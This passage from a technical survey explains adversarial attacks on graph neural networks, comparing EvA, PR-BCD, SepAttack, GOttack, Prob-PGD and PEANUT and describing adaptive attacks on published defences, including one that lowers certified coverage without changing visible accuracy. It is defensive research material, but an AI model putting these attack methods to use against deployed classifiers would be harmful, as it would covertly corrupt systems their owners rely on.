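EvA numbers every pair of nodes and stores each candidate as a list of the pairs to flip. The list can't be longer than the budget, so every candidate stays within budget without projection or rounding. Lists also save memory. For a budget of 150 flips, 1,024 candidates take up about 1.2 MB at eight bytes per number, while storing a yes or no for each of CoraML's 3.9 million pairs in every candidate would take about four billion entries.

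The search starts from random lists and repeats four steps, usually 500 times:

1. Apply each candidate's flips to the graph, run the model, and record its accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower is better.
2. Draw two candidates at random and keep the better one as a parent. Repeat to get more parents.
3. Join pieces of two parents into a new list. With one cut in the middle, the lists (3, 17, 52, 80) and (9, 21, 33, 61) could produce (3, 17, 33, 61). EvA normally makes 30 cuts.
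4. Replace each entry in the new lists with a different flip, with a probability of 1%.

This procedure can find pairs of flips that work only together. If a list happens to contain both flips, its accuracy score reflects their joint effect, and its descendants can inherit the pair.

Step 4 picks the replacement flips at random, but each must have one end at an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly. The other end can be anywhere. A flip too far from all the attacked nodes would have no effect, and a node the model already misclassifies needs no more flips.

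Accuracy can't guide a gradient attack because it stays constant under tiny changes to edge weights, so PR-BCD uses the tanh-margin loss instead. EvA only compares candidates, so it can use accuracy directly as long as the candidates differ in accuracy. They do when hundreds of nodes are attacked, but with a single target almost all candidates tie until one succeeds, so EvA also uses the tanh-margin loss in that case.

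On large graphs, EvA can divide the attacked nodes into groups. It gives each group a share of the budget proportional to its number of edges, attacks the groups in turn, and keeps the flips from earlier groups in place. With P possible flips and a budget split into δ₁ and δ₂, the number of possible lists of flips falls from about P^(δ₁+δ₂) to P^δ₁ + P^δ₂, but the search can no longer make trade-offs between groups.

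### EvA against PR-BCD

The main experiments attacked a random 10% of the nodes in the inductive setting. The budget was a share of the edges that touch those nodes, so a 10% budget on CoraML allows about 150 flips for the 281 attacked nodes. The table shows the accuracy under attack of a GCN that scored 81.1% on the clean graph. The last two columns divide the drop in correct predictions by the estimated number of flips.

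| Budget | Flips (approx.) | PR-BCD | EvA | Nodes lost per flip, PR-BCD | Nodes lost per flip, EvA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 30 | 73.2% | 69.0% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 76 | 66.5% | 53.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 152 | 58.5% | 42.0% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 303 | 47.2% | 35.4% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With small budgets, EvA caused more than one misclassified node per edge flip. This is possible because flipping an edge between two attacked nodes can make the model misclassify both, and their neighbours too. PR-BCD never reached an average of one misclassified node per flip.

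The two attacks also targeted different nodes. Both used most of a 10% budget on nodes with few edges, but EvA used more than PR-BCD on nodes with many edges and on nodes with large margins. Attacking the easiest nodes first, the strategy that motivated the tanh-margin, assumes that the attacked nodes don't affect each other. EvA's targets suggest that a better attack takes advantage of how they affect each other.

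The gap was widest on a GAT, whose accuracy with a 10% budget was 49.6% under PR-BCD and 15.3% under EvA. With seven classes, 15.3% is about what random guessing would achieve.

Stronger attacks also change how good a defence looks. A GPRGNN adversarially trained with PR-BCD kept 65.1% accuracy under a 10% PR-BCD attack and 56.9% under EvA. Without adversarial training, the figures were 57.9% and 42.2%. The training helped even against an attack that wasn't used in it, but testing with PR-BCD alone would have overstated the trained model's accuracy under attack by about eight points.

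### The objective matters more than the mutations

Akhondzadeh and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 genetic attack with their own faster code and added their changes one at a time. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on CoraML.

| Search | 2% budget | 10% budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 genetic attack, rebuilt | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| With targeted mutation | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| With accuracy as the objective | 69.4% | 48.3% |
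| With both (EvA) | 69.0% | 42.0% |

At 10%, changing the objective from cross-entropy to accuracy lowered the result by 28.5 points, while targeted mutation alone lowered it by 8.1. The rebuilt attack with the new objective already beat PR-BCD by ten points. Much of the early searches' poor reputation therefore seems to come from their use of cross-entropy.

The objective doesn't explain all of EvA's lead over PR-BCD. PR-BCD never used cross-entropy in these tests, and EvA was only slightly weaker when it used the tanh-margin instead of accuracy. Attacks on single nodes offer a cleaner comparison because both methods use the tanh-margin. With up to ten flips per node on CoraML, PR-BCD failed to fool 16 nodes and EvA failed on two. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima that EvA's varied population can escape.

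A search that needs no gradient can also optimise objectives that are awkward to differentiate, such as reducing the number of predictions that a robustness certificate covers. This certificate takes a majority vote over many randomly altered graphs, and EvA directly minimises the share of certified nodes. On CoraML this share fell while the voting model's accuracy stayed the same, so an owner who checked accuracy on labelled nodes would not have noticed the attack.

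EvA also attacks conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. Conformal prediction uses separate labelled nodes to set the threshold for including a class. On a graph, those nodes exchange messages with the test nodes, so an edge flip can disturb both the threshold and the predictions. EvA made the sets miss the true class more often than the guarantee allows. In separate runs, it made the sets larger and so less useful.

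Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) also use evolutionary search in *GraphTextack*, an attack on GNNs that rely on a language model to process text. They add new nodes to the graph and use the search to choose both the nodes' edges and their content. They report that the attack beat 12 others on five datasets.

### Where gradients keep up

PR-BCD did better than EvA when the attack could make only one flip at a single target. Crossover has nothing to combine when each candidate contains one flip, so EvA can only draw flips at random. With its usual settings, it would draw 1,024 flips at the start and about ten more in each of 500 rounds, or about 6,100 in total. A target on CoraML has 2,809 possible flips, so by a rough calculation EvA would miss the best one about one time in nine. Trying all 2,809 in order would take fewer tries and always find it.

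Akhondzadeh and colleagues say that a greedy approach can find the optimum for budgets of up to two flips. This is true for one flip if the attacker measures each candidate's true effect. With two flips, a greedy approach can miss the best pair, as in the earlier example of two flips that work only together.

EvA also struggles with very long lists. The next table compares four graphs at a 10% budget, with the number of flips again estimated from the number of edges. The model is a GCN on the three citation networks. The fourth graph, Amazon Computers, links products that customers often buy together.

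| Graph | Flips (approx.) | PR-BCD | EvA | EvA's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | 90 | 74.3% | 58.3% | 16.0 |
| CoraML | 150 | 58.5% | 42.0% | 16.5 |
| PubMed | 840 | 55.5% | 42.9% | 12.6 |
| Amazon Computers | 4,700 | 62.0% | 60.1% | 1.9 |

On Amazon Computers the lead is smaller than the variation between runs. Amazon Computers is also much denser than CoraML, with an average degree of about 36 against six, so the number of flips may not be the only reason. But a list of 4,700 flips is hard to improve by random replacement, because most single changes barely affect the accuracy and 500 rounds don't allow many changes.

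The ogbn-arxiv results fit this pattern. Without dividing the nodes into groups, EvA was slightly stronger than PR-BCD at budgets of 0.1% and 0.5% but weaker at 1%, where model accuracy was 66.9% under EvA and 66.3% under PR-BCD. Dividing the nodes lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1% at the 1% budget, and from 63.5% to 47.6% at 10%. It also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA, so some of EvA's success on this graph comes from a technique that gradient attacks can also use.

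In another test on ogbn-arxiv, the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes, much like someone who had bought 1,000 accounts on a social network, and tried to make the model misclassify 1,500 others. EvA led by 5.6 points at a 1% budget but by only 0.8 at 5%.

The lead was also much smaller in the transductive setting. On CoraML with a 10% budget, EvA brought the GCN's accuracy down to 60.5%, compared with 65.5% for PR-BCD. That is a lead of 5 points, down from 16.5 in the inductive setting. With a 20% budget, PR-BCD was ahead, bringing accuracy down to 56.1% compared with 57.4% for EvA. Each of these differences is within a few points of the variation between data splits. It is unclear why the lead depends on the setting, but because it does, the inductive figures can't be compared with the many older results from transductive tests.

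When the number of flips at each node was limited, EvA beat LR-BCD at every budget on CoraML, but on PubMed LR-BCD overtook it at a budget of 10%. At 15%, the GCN's accuracy was 56.8% under LR-BCD and 61.0% under EvA.

### Equal time and memory

With its usual settings, EvA evaluates 512,000 altered graphs, while PR-BCD runs 600 rounds of gradient steps. The difference in computation is smaller than this ratio, because each PR-BCD round needs a backward pass and works on a graph with up to 500,000 fractional edges added, while each of EvA's candidates adds only a few hundred whole edges. EvA can also combine many candidates into one large graph of separate parts and run the model on all of them together, which saves time but uses more memory.

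Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared EvA and PR-BCD on PubMed with various settings. With less than a minute of computing time, the two attacks did about equally well. EvA kept improving with more rounds or a larger population, while PR-BCD hardly changed with more rounds or a larger block. On ogbn-arxiv, raising PR-BCD's block from three million to ten million pairs still left it far behind the version of EvA that divides the nodes. EvA's large leads in the main tables therefore depend on giving it enough computation, but running PR-BCD for longer would not have closed the gap.

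A researcher with a copy of the model can run half a million evaluations, but that many queries to somebody else's system would be conspicuous, and perhaps impossible. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this. EvA is black-box in the sense that it needs no gradients, but it does need the correct classes of the attacked nodes to calculate accuracy.

### How close is any attack to the best possible one?

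Exhaustive search gives an exact answer when there are few options, as with the single deletions that Dai and colleagues tried. The graph's size didn't matter there because only edges near the target counted. The problem becomes hard as the number of flips grows. For one target on CoraML, there are 2,809 ways to flip one of its possible edges, 3.9 million ways to flip two and 3.7 billion ways to flip three. For a global attack with 152 flips, the number of possible sets of flips has more than 700 digits.

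Mixed-integer programming can find an optimal set of edge flips without trying every set. It assigns a binary variable to each possible flip and to each ReLU that might switch on or off, and describes the network with linear constraints. The solver tracks the best attack found so far and an upper bound on any attack's success, and the attack is optimal when the two meet. A global attack on CoraML, against a two-layer GCN with 64 hidden units, would need about 3.9 million variables for the flips and 180,000 for the ReLUs. Degree normalisation complicates the constraints because the model divides by quantities that the flips change. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables, so the method suits small graphs or short lists of candidate edges.

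Certificates can put an upper bound on the possible damage on larger graphs, but the collective certificates described earlier don't cover added edges, which these attacks rely on. Without such a bound, the best available evidence comes from comparing attacks. If one attack does more damage than another within the same budget, the weaker attack missed the optimum by at least the difference.

By that measure, PR-BCD was at least 16.5 points from the optimum on CoraML with a 10% budget. EvA without division was at least 15.9 points from it on ogbn-arxiv, also with a 10% budget, because dividing the nodes improved the attack by that much. EvA was also at least 4.2 points from the optimum on PubMed with per-node limits and a 15% budget, where LR-BCD beat it.

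These comparisons can show that an attack is poor, but they can't show that it is close to the best possible unless it brings accuracy near zero. With a 20% budget on CoraML, EvA reduced the GAT's accuracy to 8.1%, so no attack could have lowered it by more than another 8.1 points. The GCN's accuracy at the same budget was still 35.4%, and nobody knows how much further a better search could lower it.

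## Can an attack be computed from the structure of the graph?

An attack can be computed only in part from the structure of the graph. An attacker can use the structure to find nodes that influence many others, but not to work out what to change at those nodes to cause errors. Attacks that start from the structure therefore also use other information, such as the model's weights or outputs, a surrogate model, or the node features.

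### One allocation over nodes, one direction over features

Mafi and colleagues turned this division into a theorem about attacks on node features. The attacker chooses a matrix ΔX of feature changes that moves the model's outputs as far as possible. To make the problem solvable, they simplify it twice. They first remove the nonlinear functions from an L-layer GCN, as Nettack does, so that all its weight matrices multiply into a single matrix W and the outputs change by Â^L ΔX W. They then relax the budget. If features are binary and the attacker may flip γ of them, each flip adds 1 to the sum of the squared entries of ΔX. The relaxed problem allows any ΔX, including fractions, whose squared entries add up to at most γ:

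$$\max_{\Delta X}\; \|\hat A^L\, \Delta X\, W\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2 \le \gamma$$

An eigenvector of Â is a pattern of values over the nodes that message passing only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue η. Every ΔX is a sum of such patterns vᵢ, each paired with a vector εᵢ of feature changes. After L rounds, pattern i has the factor ηᵢ^L, so the objective is at most

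$$\sum_i \eta_i^{2L}\, \|W^\top \varepsilon_i\|^2 \;\le\; \lambda_1 \sum_i \|\varepsilon_i\|^2 \;\le\; \lambda_1 \gamma$$

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ. The first inequality holds because no eigenvalue of Â is larger than 1 in size and because W can't stretch the square of any vector by more than λ₁.

The attacker reaches this limit by spending the whole budget on a pattern with η = 1 and on w₁, the feature direction that W stretches most. The pattern with η = 1 gives each node the value √d̃, where d̃ is its degree including the self-edge. To check this, note that each neighbour u of node v sends √d̃ᵤ/√(d̃ᵤd̃ᵥ) = 1/√d̃ᵥ. Node v adds up d̃ᵥ such messages, counting its own, and ends with √d̃ᵥ again. The best attack on the relaxed problem is therefore

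$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; \frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{\|\sqrt{\tilde d}\|}\; w_1^\top$$

Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle. The allocation over nodes depends only on their degrees, and the feature direction depends only on the weights. Adding layers changes w₁ but not the allocation. Their attack, SepAttack, computes both factors without backpropagation.

### A star with four leaves

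In a graph with one centre joined to four leaves, the centre has degree 5 and each leaf has degree 2, counting self-edges. These degrees sum to 13, so the centre gets 5/13 of the squared budget and each leaf gets 2/13.

If γ is 13, the attack moves the centre's features by √5 ≈ 2.24 along w₁ and each leaf's by √2 ≈ 1.41. One round of message passing doesn't shrink these changes. The centre gets 0.45 from its own change and 0.45 from each of the four leaves, which adds up to 2.24. Each leaf gets 0.71 from its own change and 0.71 from the centre, which adds up to 1.41.

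Other allocations lose some of their strength. If the attacker perturbs only the centre, 39% of the squared perturbation is left after two rounds. If the attacker pushes two leaves one way and two the opposite way, 6% is left, because the messages cancel at the centre. But splitting the perturbation equally among all five nodes keeps 96%. On this graph, pushing connected nodes in the same direction matters far more than matching the allocation to their degrees.

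### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem measures how far the outputs move, not how many predictions change. In the linear model, the attack moves every node's class scores in the same direction, so it cannot cause errors on nodes that belong to the class that gains most. The movement is also proportional to √d̃, so scores move least for nodes with few edges, which are the majority in citation networks.

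The upper bound λ₁γ doesn't generally hold for the real GCN with its nonlinear functions, although Mafi and colleagues also state that it does. One counterexample is a single node with one binary feature x and a two-layer GCN with two hidden units. The first-layer weights are +1 and −1, and both second-layer weights are +1. In the linear model the two paths cancel, so λ₁ and the bound are both 0. The real model computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so flipping x from 0 to 1 changes its output by 1.

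The result also doesn't extend to edges, because even the linear model's output isn't linear in edge flips. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute w₁, so SepAttack is a white-box attack.

### Faster than Nettack, on a different formula

The main comparison with earlier attacks used 40 correctly classified targets per dataset, a two-layer GCN and five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified when the attacker could change only each target's own binary features.

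| Attack | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | CiteSeer, 1 flip | CiteSeer, 5 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SepAttack | 13.0% | 23.0% | 8.5% | 19.5% |
| Nettack | 8.0% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

SepAttack also did better than Nettack when both could change only the target's neighbours. It took about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora and was roughly 70 times as fast as Nettack.

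These results provide little evidence about the degree rule, because the experiment didn't use it. Mafi and colleagues derive a different formula for attacking a single target t, which maximises the gap between the scores of the runner-up class c′ and the true class c. The allocation over nodes is t's column of Â^L, which measures how strongly each node influences t, and the feature direction is the difference between the columns of W for c′ and c. If only the target's own features can change, no allocation over nodes is needed and only the weights matter.

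The product of the two factors is exactly the gradient of the score gap in the linear model, so "gradient-free" means that the attack uses an explicit formula for this gradient instead of backpropagation. Nettack also scores feature changes on a linear model, so SepAttack's lead probably comes from something else. SepAttack uses the weights of the model under attack, whereas Nettack normally uses a surrogate and restricts which words it can add.

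Both baselines are old (2018 and 2019), and the success rates are low for an attack on graphs compared with those of edge attacks. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, one edge flip chosen by FGA fooled a larger share of targets on Cora than five feature flips did here, although the two studies selected their targets differently.

### Randomising each factor

In a separate experiment, Mafi and colleagues tested the theorem's formula on the full nonlinear GCN. The attacker could change every node's features by fractional amounts, with a total size (the square root of the summed squares) of 10. They then replaced one factor of the formula at a time with a random vector. The table shows the model's accuracy.

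| Graph | Clean | Degree allocation, random direction | Random allocation, w₁ | Both factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 82.6% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 65.4% |
| CiteSeer | 74.6% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 62.1% |
| Cora-ML | 85.5% | 85.4% | 74.3% | 28.1% |
| PubMed | 86.1% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 42.4% |

The attack in the third column comes closest to one computed from structure alone, and it does no damage because a random direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of features is almost perpendicular to any direction that changes the model's output.

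The fourth column overstates how much degrees matter, because the random allocation contained both positive and negative values, which cancel between neighbours as they do on the star. A fairer comparison gives every node the same change along w₁, and this did only 3 to 10 percentage points less damage than the degree rule at this budget. On PubMed, at the largest budget, adding the same amount to every feature of every node did slightly more damage than SepAttack.

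### Transfer to other architectures

Mafi and colleagues expected the attack to work on other architectures that shared w₁, because node degrees are the same for every GNN trained on a given graph. They computed perturbations on a GCN and applied them unchanged to GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet. Transfer efficiency is the drop in accuracy on the new model divided by the drop on the GCN. With continuous features, it was 97.5% to 101.6% on Cora-ML and 99.5% to 103.8% on PubMed.

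Gradient attacks on the features transferred about as well on those two graphs, with every result within six points of 100%. They also caused a larger drop in the GCN's accuracy in most cases. The next table gives these drops in percentage points. The one-step attack is a version of FGSM that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each entry.

| Graph | Features | SepAttack | One-step gradient | PGD, 40 steps |
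| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | continuous | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |
| Cora | binary | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| CiteSeer | binary | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |

PGD, which is borrowed from image classification, was a stronger attack than SepAttack on all four graphs. It also transferred better on Cora and CiteSeer, the two graphs with binary features. Its transfer rates were 75% to 92% on Cora, compared with 27% to 73% for SepAttack, and 64% to 88% on CiteSeer, compared with 20% to 43%. The models don't share w₁ on these two graphs, and the degree allocation can't compensate for a feature direction that suits only one model.

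SepAttack beat the gradient attacks on three heterophilic graphs of web pages, by 6.5 to 11.9 points on average, and its results varied less from run to run. The theorem doesn't explain this success. Its proof shows that the largest eigenvalue of Â is 1 for any undirected graph, but Mafi and colleagues report values of 2.23 to 2.30 for these three graphs. Perhaps they kept the direction of the hyperlinks, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply.

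### Training against a formula

With a formula for the worst perturbation, the model's owner can do adversarial training without the slow step of running an attack before every update of the weights. SepAT, the defence that Mafi and colleagues derive from the theorem, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_L|}\sum_{u \in V_L}\; \sum_{s \in \{+1,-1\}} \big\| f_\theta(A, X + s\,\Delta X^*)_u - f_\theta(A, X)_u \big\|^2$$

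where V_L is the set of labelled nodes and α sets the strength of the penalty. The training uses both signs because ReLU responds differently to a push up and a push down. The degree allocation never changes, and updating w₁ takes one cheap matrix calculation per step. It wouldn't help to penalise large weights instead. Halving W halves the effect of the attack, but it also halves the gaps between the correct and incorrect classes.

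With the same total size of 10, SepAT raised accuracy under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on CiteSeer, while lowering accuracy on clean data by 0.5 and 1.7 points. On PubMed, accuracy under attack rose by only 2.0 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.2. The test used the same attack as the training, so it doesn't show whether the models would withstand perturbations in another direction. The size of the attack's effect also depends on the set-up. An undefended GCN on Cora kept 65.4% accuracy in the experiment with randomised factors but only 16.0% here, with a different training split.

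### Choosing nodes without seeing the model

The link between random walks and influential nodes is older than the separation principle. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) considers an attacker who sees the graph but neither the model's parameters nor its predictions. He may change the features of 1% of the nodes, but not those of the best-connected 10% or 30%, just as a spammer can't take over celebrity accounts. He adds the same vector to every node he picks, so his main choice is which nodes to change.

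They showed that, for a GCN that averages over neighbours, the expected first-order increase in the loss from changing node i is proportional to

$$I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

where M describes a random walk that moves to a neighbour, or stays put, with equal probability. The score adds up the chances that walks from all the nodes end at i after L steps. It resembles PageRank, which ranks web pages by a similar random walk. The proof assumes that every path through the network's ReLUs is active with the same probability, and that labels and errors follow the same distribution at every node.

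On the star, with L = 4, the centre scores 1.92 and each leaf 0.77. As shares of the total of 5, these are almost exactly 5/13 and 2/13, because a long random walk on a connected graph visits each node in proportion to d̃. The separation principle divides the squared budget among the nodes in the same proportion.

Picking the highest-scoring nodes raised the loss almost linearly as the perturbation grew, but accuracy soon stopped falling. The table gives accuracy when the attack could not select the top 10% of nodes. JK-Net is a seven-layer GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers.

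| Graph and model | Clean | Random nodes | Highest degree | Random-walk score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora, GCN | 85.6% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 75.1% | 71.3% | 67.5% | 69.9% | 65.1% |
| Cora, JK-Net | 86.2% | 68.8% | 60.7% | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| PubMed, JK-Net | 85.8% | 75.9% | 63.4% | 70.7% | 62.1% |

On Cora with JK-Net, choosing nodes by score worked worse than choosing them at random. Nodes with high scores often influence the same neighbours, so the attacker wastes effort on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Cross-entropy causes the same problem in edge attacks, but here it occurs without any gradient from the model.

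The correction is greedy. For each node, Ma and colleagues list the 30 nodes that influence it most. They pick the candidate that appears on the most lists, delete those lists, rule out the candidate's immediate neighbours, and repeat. This made the attack much stronger against JK-Net, but picking the nodes with the highest degree did slightly more damage against GCN on Cora.

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, replaced the correction with a more principled rule. In a simplified GCN, the model misclassifies node j once the chosen nodes' total influence on it passes a threshold, which equals j's margin divided by the effect of the feature change. The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, so he treats them as random. If they follow a uniform distribution up to some value a, he should choose the set S that maximises

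$$\sum_j \min\Big(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji},\; a\Big)$$

The cap a stops the score from rising when a node is pushed further than necessary. Suppose nodes A and B each have an influence of 0.02 on the same three nodes, C has an influence of 0.02 on two others, and a is 0.01. The original score ranks A and B first. With the cap, B adds nothing once A is chosen, so the attacker picks A and C and reaches five nodes instead of three. The better of two versions of this rule lowered accuracy by up to 2.4 points more than the earlier greedy correction on Cora and Citeseer, and by 1.4 to 5.2 points more on PubMed.

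Neither paper computes the feature change itself from the graph. The 2020 experiments chose the 2% of features with the largest average gradients in the attacked model, to stand in for what an attacker would know about the subject. The 2021 experiments chose the features using 20 separately trained GCNs, which is closer to what an outsider could do.

### Picking edges by a node's role

For edges, a structural rule can at least shorten the list of candidates. Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, sort nodes by the positions they occupy in small connected subgraphs of five nodes. There are 73 such positions, called orbits. A node at the end of a chain of five, for example, is in orbit 15. The attack has three steps:

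1. Count how often each node occupies each orbit, and label the node with its two most frequent ones.
2. Keep only nodes labelled 15 and 18, which are positions three or four edges from another end of the subgraph.
3. Score a flip between the target and each remaining node on a linearised surrogate GCN, as Nettack does, and make the most damaging one.

The attacker needs the whole graph and the training labels, and the owner trains the model after the attack. The graph's structure narrows the search for an edge to change, but the attacker still needs a surrogate model to choose one.

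Orbits 15 and 18 were chosen because nodes on the periphery tend to be far from the target and so belong to other classes. Nettack's first flips give this some support. On Cora, 77% of them involved such nodes, which make up 24% of the graph, and on PolBlogs the figures were 97.5% and 9%. But they were 25% and 20% on PubMed, and 2.5% and 3% on BlogCatalog, a heterophilic graph, so the pattern isn't universal. Degree normalisation may explain part of it, since nodes at the ends of chains usually have few edges.

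With one flip, GOttack had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 7 of 15 combinations of graph and model. Only one of those leads exceeded a percentage point. Alom and colleagues give overall rates of 52.1% for GOttack and 47.0% for Nettack, which are the medians of the 15 results. The means are closer, at 45.9% and 44.8%. SGA, which searches only the target's neighbourhood, has a slightly higher mean of 46.3%.

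The time GOttack saves also varies. On BlogCatalog, it took 512 seconds and Nettack took 917, but FGA was faster than both at 223. On PubMed, GOttack and Nettack took about the same time.

### Correlated features make flips add up

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, come closer to an edge version of the separation principle. They ask how far a set of flips moves the result of message passing on average, given how the nodes' features vary together. Let K be the matrix of average products of two nodes' features. If the model simply adds up neighbours' features, the expected squared change is

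$$\sum_{\{u,v\}} (K_{uu} + K_{vv}) + 2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}} \sigma_{uv}\,\sigma_{uv'}\,K_{vv'}$$

where the first sum runs over the flips and the second over pairs of flips that share a node u. The sign σ is +1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one.

The second sum gives the interaction between flips explicitly. Suppose every Kᵥᵥ is 1. Two flips with no node in common contribute 4. Adding edges from u to two nodes with K = 0.5 between them contributes 5, because the two nodes' messages reinforce each other. If K is −0.5, adding both edges contributes only 3, but adding one and deleting the other contributes 5. The total therefore tends to be larger when the flips are concentrated on one node, removing neighbours of one kind and adding neighbours of another.

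The resulting attack, Prob-PGD, needs the graph, the features and the general form of the message passing, but no weights or labels. It still finds the flips with projected gradient descent, using this formula in place of the model's loss.

On Cora, with 1,000 changed edges, Prob-PGD lowered a fixed GCN's accuracy from 80.1% to 77.9%, barely more than random flips, which lowered it to 78.3%. The large change in the GCN's outputs mostly didn't change its predictions. In the 2019 experiments by Xu and colleagues, PGD guided by the model's loss raised the error on Cora by 22 points with a similar budget. Prob-PGD's structural objective worked better on a version of GIN that adds up neighbours' messages without normalising them, lowering accuracy from 74.9% to 56.7%, against 71.8% for random flips. It also worked on the small molecules of MUTAG, where changing 5% of the edges lowered a GCN's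 accuracy from 70.0% to 42.9%.

### Injecting nodes along an eigenvector

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) leaves the existing graph unchanged and adds new nodes after training. These nodes can do harm even if their features are all zero, because they collect features from real nodes in the first round of message passing and send the mixture back in the second.

For a two-layer linear GNN, the strongest set of new edges follows an eigenvector, much as in the separation principle. This eigenvector comes from a matrix that compares the transformed features of every pair of nodes, rather than from the graph itself. Computing the eigenvector requires the model's weights, but Kohli and Sikdar approximate it from the model's outputs with a single query. The attacker must see the outputs for all nodes but needs no gradients or surrogate model.

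The table shows how many percentage points a linear GNN lost on Cora, from a clean accuracy of 86.9%. The third column uses the leading eigenvector of the adjacency matrix, which depends only on the graph's structure.

| New nodes | Random edge weights | Adjacency eigenvector | PEANUT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 33.3 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| 10% | 56.4 | 0.4 | 58.7 |

The structural eigenvector had almost no effect, while random weights were nearly as effective as the full attack. The budget helps explain why random weights did so well. It limits the sum of the squared edge weights to 625 for 135 new nodes, which allows 625 whole edges. But the attacker can instead spread it over all 365,580 possible new edges at a weight of about 0.04 each, and these weights add up to roughly 15,000, almost three times the number of edges in Cora. A limit on squared weights, borrowed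 from continuous inputs, is therefore very loose when edges can be fractional.

A system that accepts only whole edges would block this version of the attack. GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours, lost only 3.1 points with 5% new nodes. When the new nodes had random features instead of zeros, it lost 54.5 points with PEANUT's edge weights and 52.5 with random weights, so the features caused most of the loss.

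Traffic forecasting is a fairer test because its graphs already have weighted edges. On the largest of three road networks, with 1,026 nodes, PEANUT raised the average forecasting error from 3.5 to 5.8 at the highest budget. Random weights raised it to 8.7, and weights based only on node degrees raised it to 9.7.

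## How must an attack be rebuilt for each kind of model?

Most of the attacks described so far follow the gradients of a GCN or a simplified GCN. Those gradients can be misleading or vanish if the model filters edges or uses distances between nodes instead of edges, and an adjacency matrix can't represent several edges between the same two nodes. In these cases, the attacker has to replace the part that causes the problem with a smooth substitute during the search, then test the resulting changes on the original model.

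### Testing a defence with an attack designed for it

Research on images had already shown why attacks need to be adapted to each defence. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine defences that had seemed strong because they gave attackers misleading gradients. Adaptive attacks have since become the standard test for image defences.

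*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers working on graphs had almost entirely ignored this lesson. Researchers usually tested a defence by computing edge flips on an undefended GCN, often with Nettack or Metattack, and reusing them on the defended model. Some reported using PGD, but they almost never ran it on their own defence. A test with reused flips shows only that the defence stops flips chosen for a different model.

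The researchers sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven before running any experiments. They then adapted the attacks to each one:

| Defence | What it does | How the attack changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Considers only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation | Weights each flip by how much of it survives the approximation |
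| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | Uses several models with different random starts, and drops a costly term from their training loss |
| GRAND | Trains on features that it randomly sets to zero and spreads along the edges | Fixes the randomness, and starts from flips found against ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes and cuts the most dissimilar | Keeps the cut-off from suppressing gradients |
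| RGCN | Represents nodes as bell-shaped distributions and plays down uncertain values | Follows the gradient directly, with one constant raised for numerical stability |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median | Measures distances to all nodes, so that absent edges also have gradients |

The first version of the attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop. SVD-GCN took three days, because tiny changes to the graph make the gradient of its approximation unstable. The researchers avoided that gradient by splitting the altered matrix into the clean matrix A and the attacker's changes δA:

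$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + W \circ \delta A, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii} + P_{jj})$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation, ∘ multiplies matching entries, and P is the projection onto the eigenvectors that SVD-GCN keeps. Each Pᵢᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change at node i survives. With 50 eigenvectors, the Pᵢᵢ sum to 50, so they average only 0.02 over the 2,485 nodes in the researchers' version of Cora ML. An attack designed for an ordinary GCN therefore spends much of its budget on flips that the approximation nearly erases. The adapted attack concentrates on the flips that survive, which tend to be between nodes with many edges.

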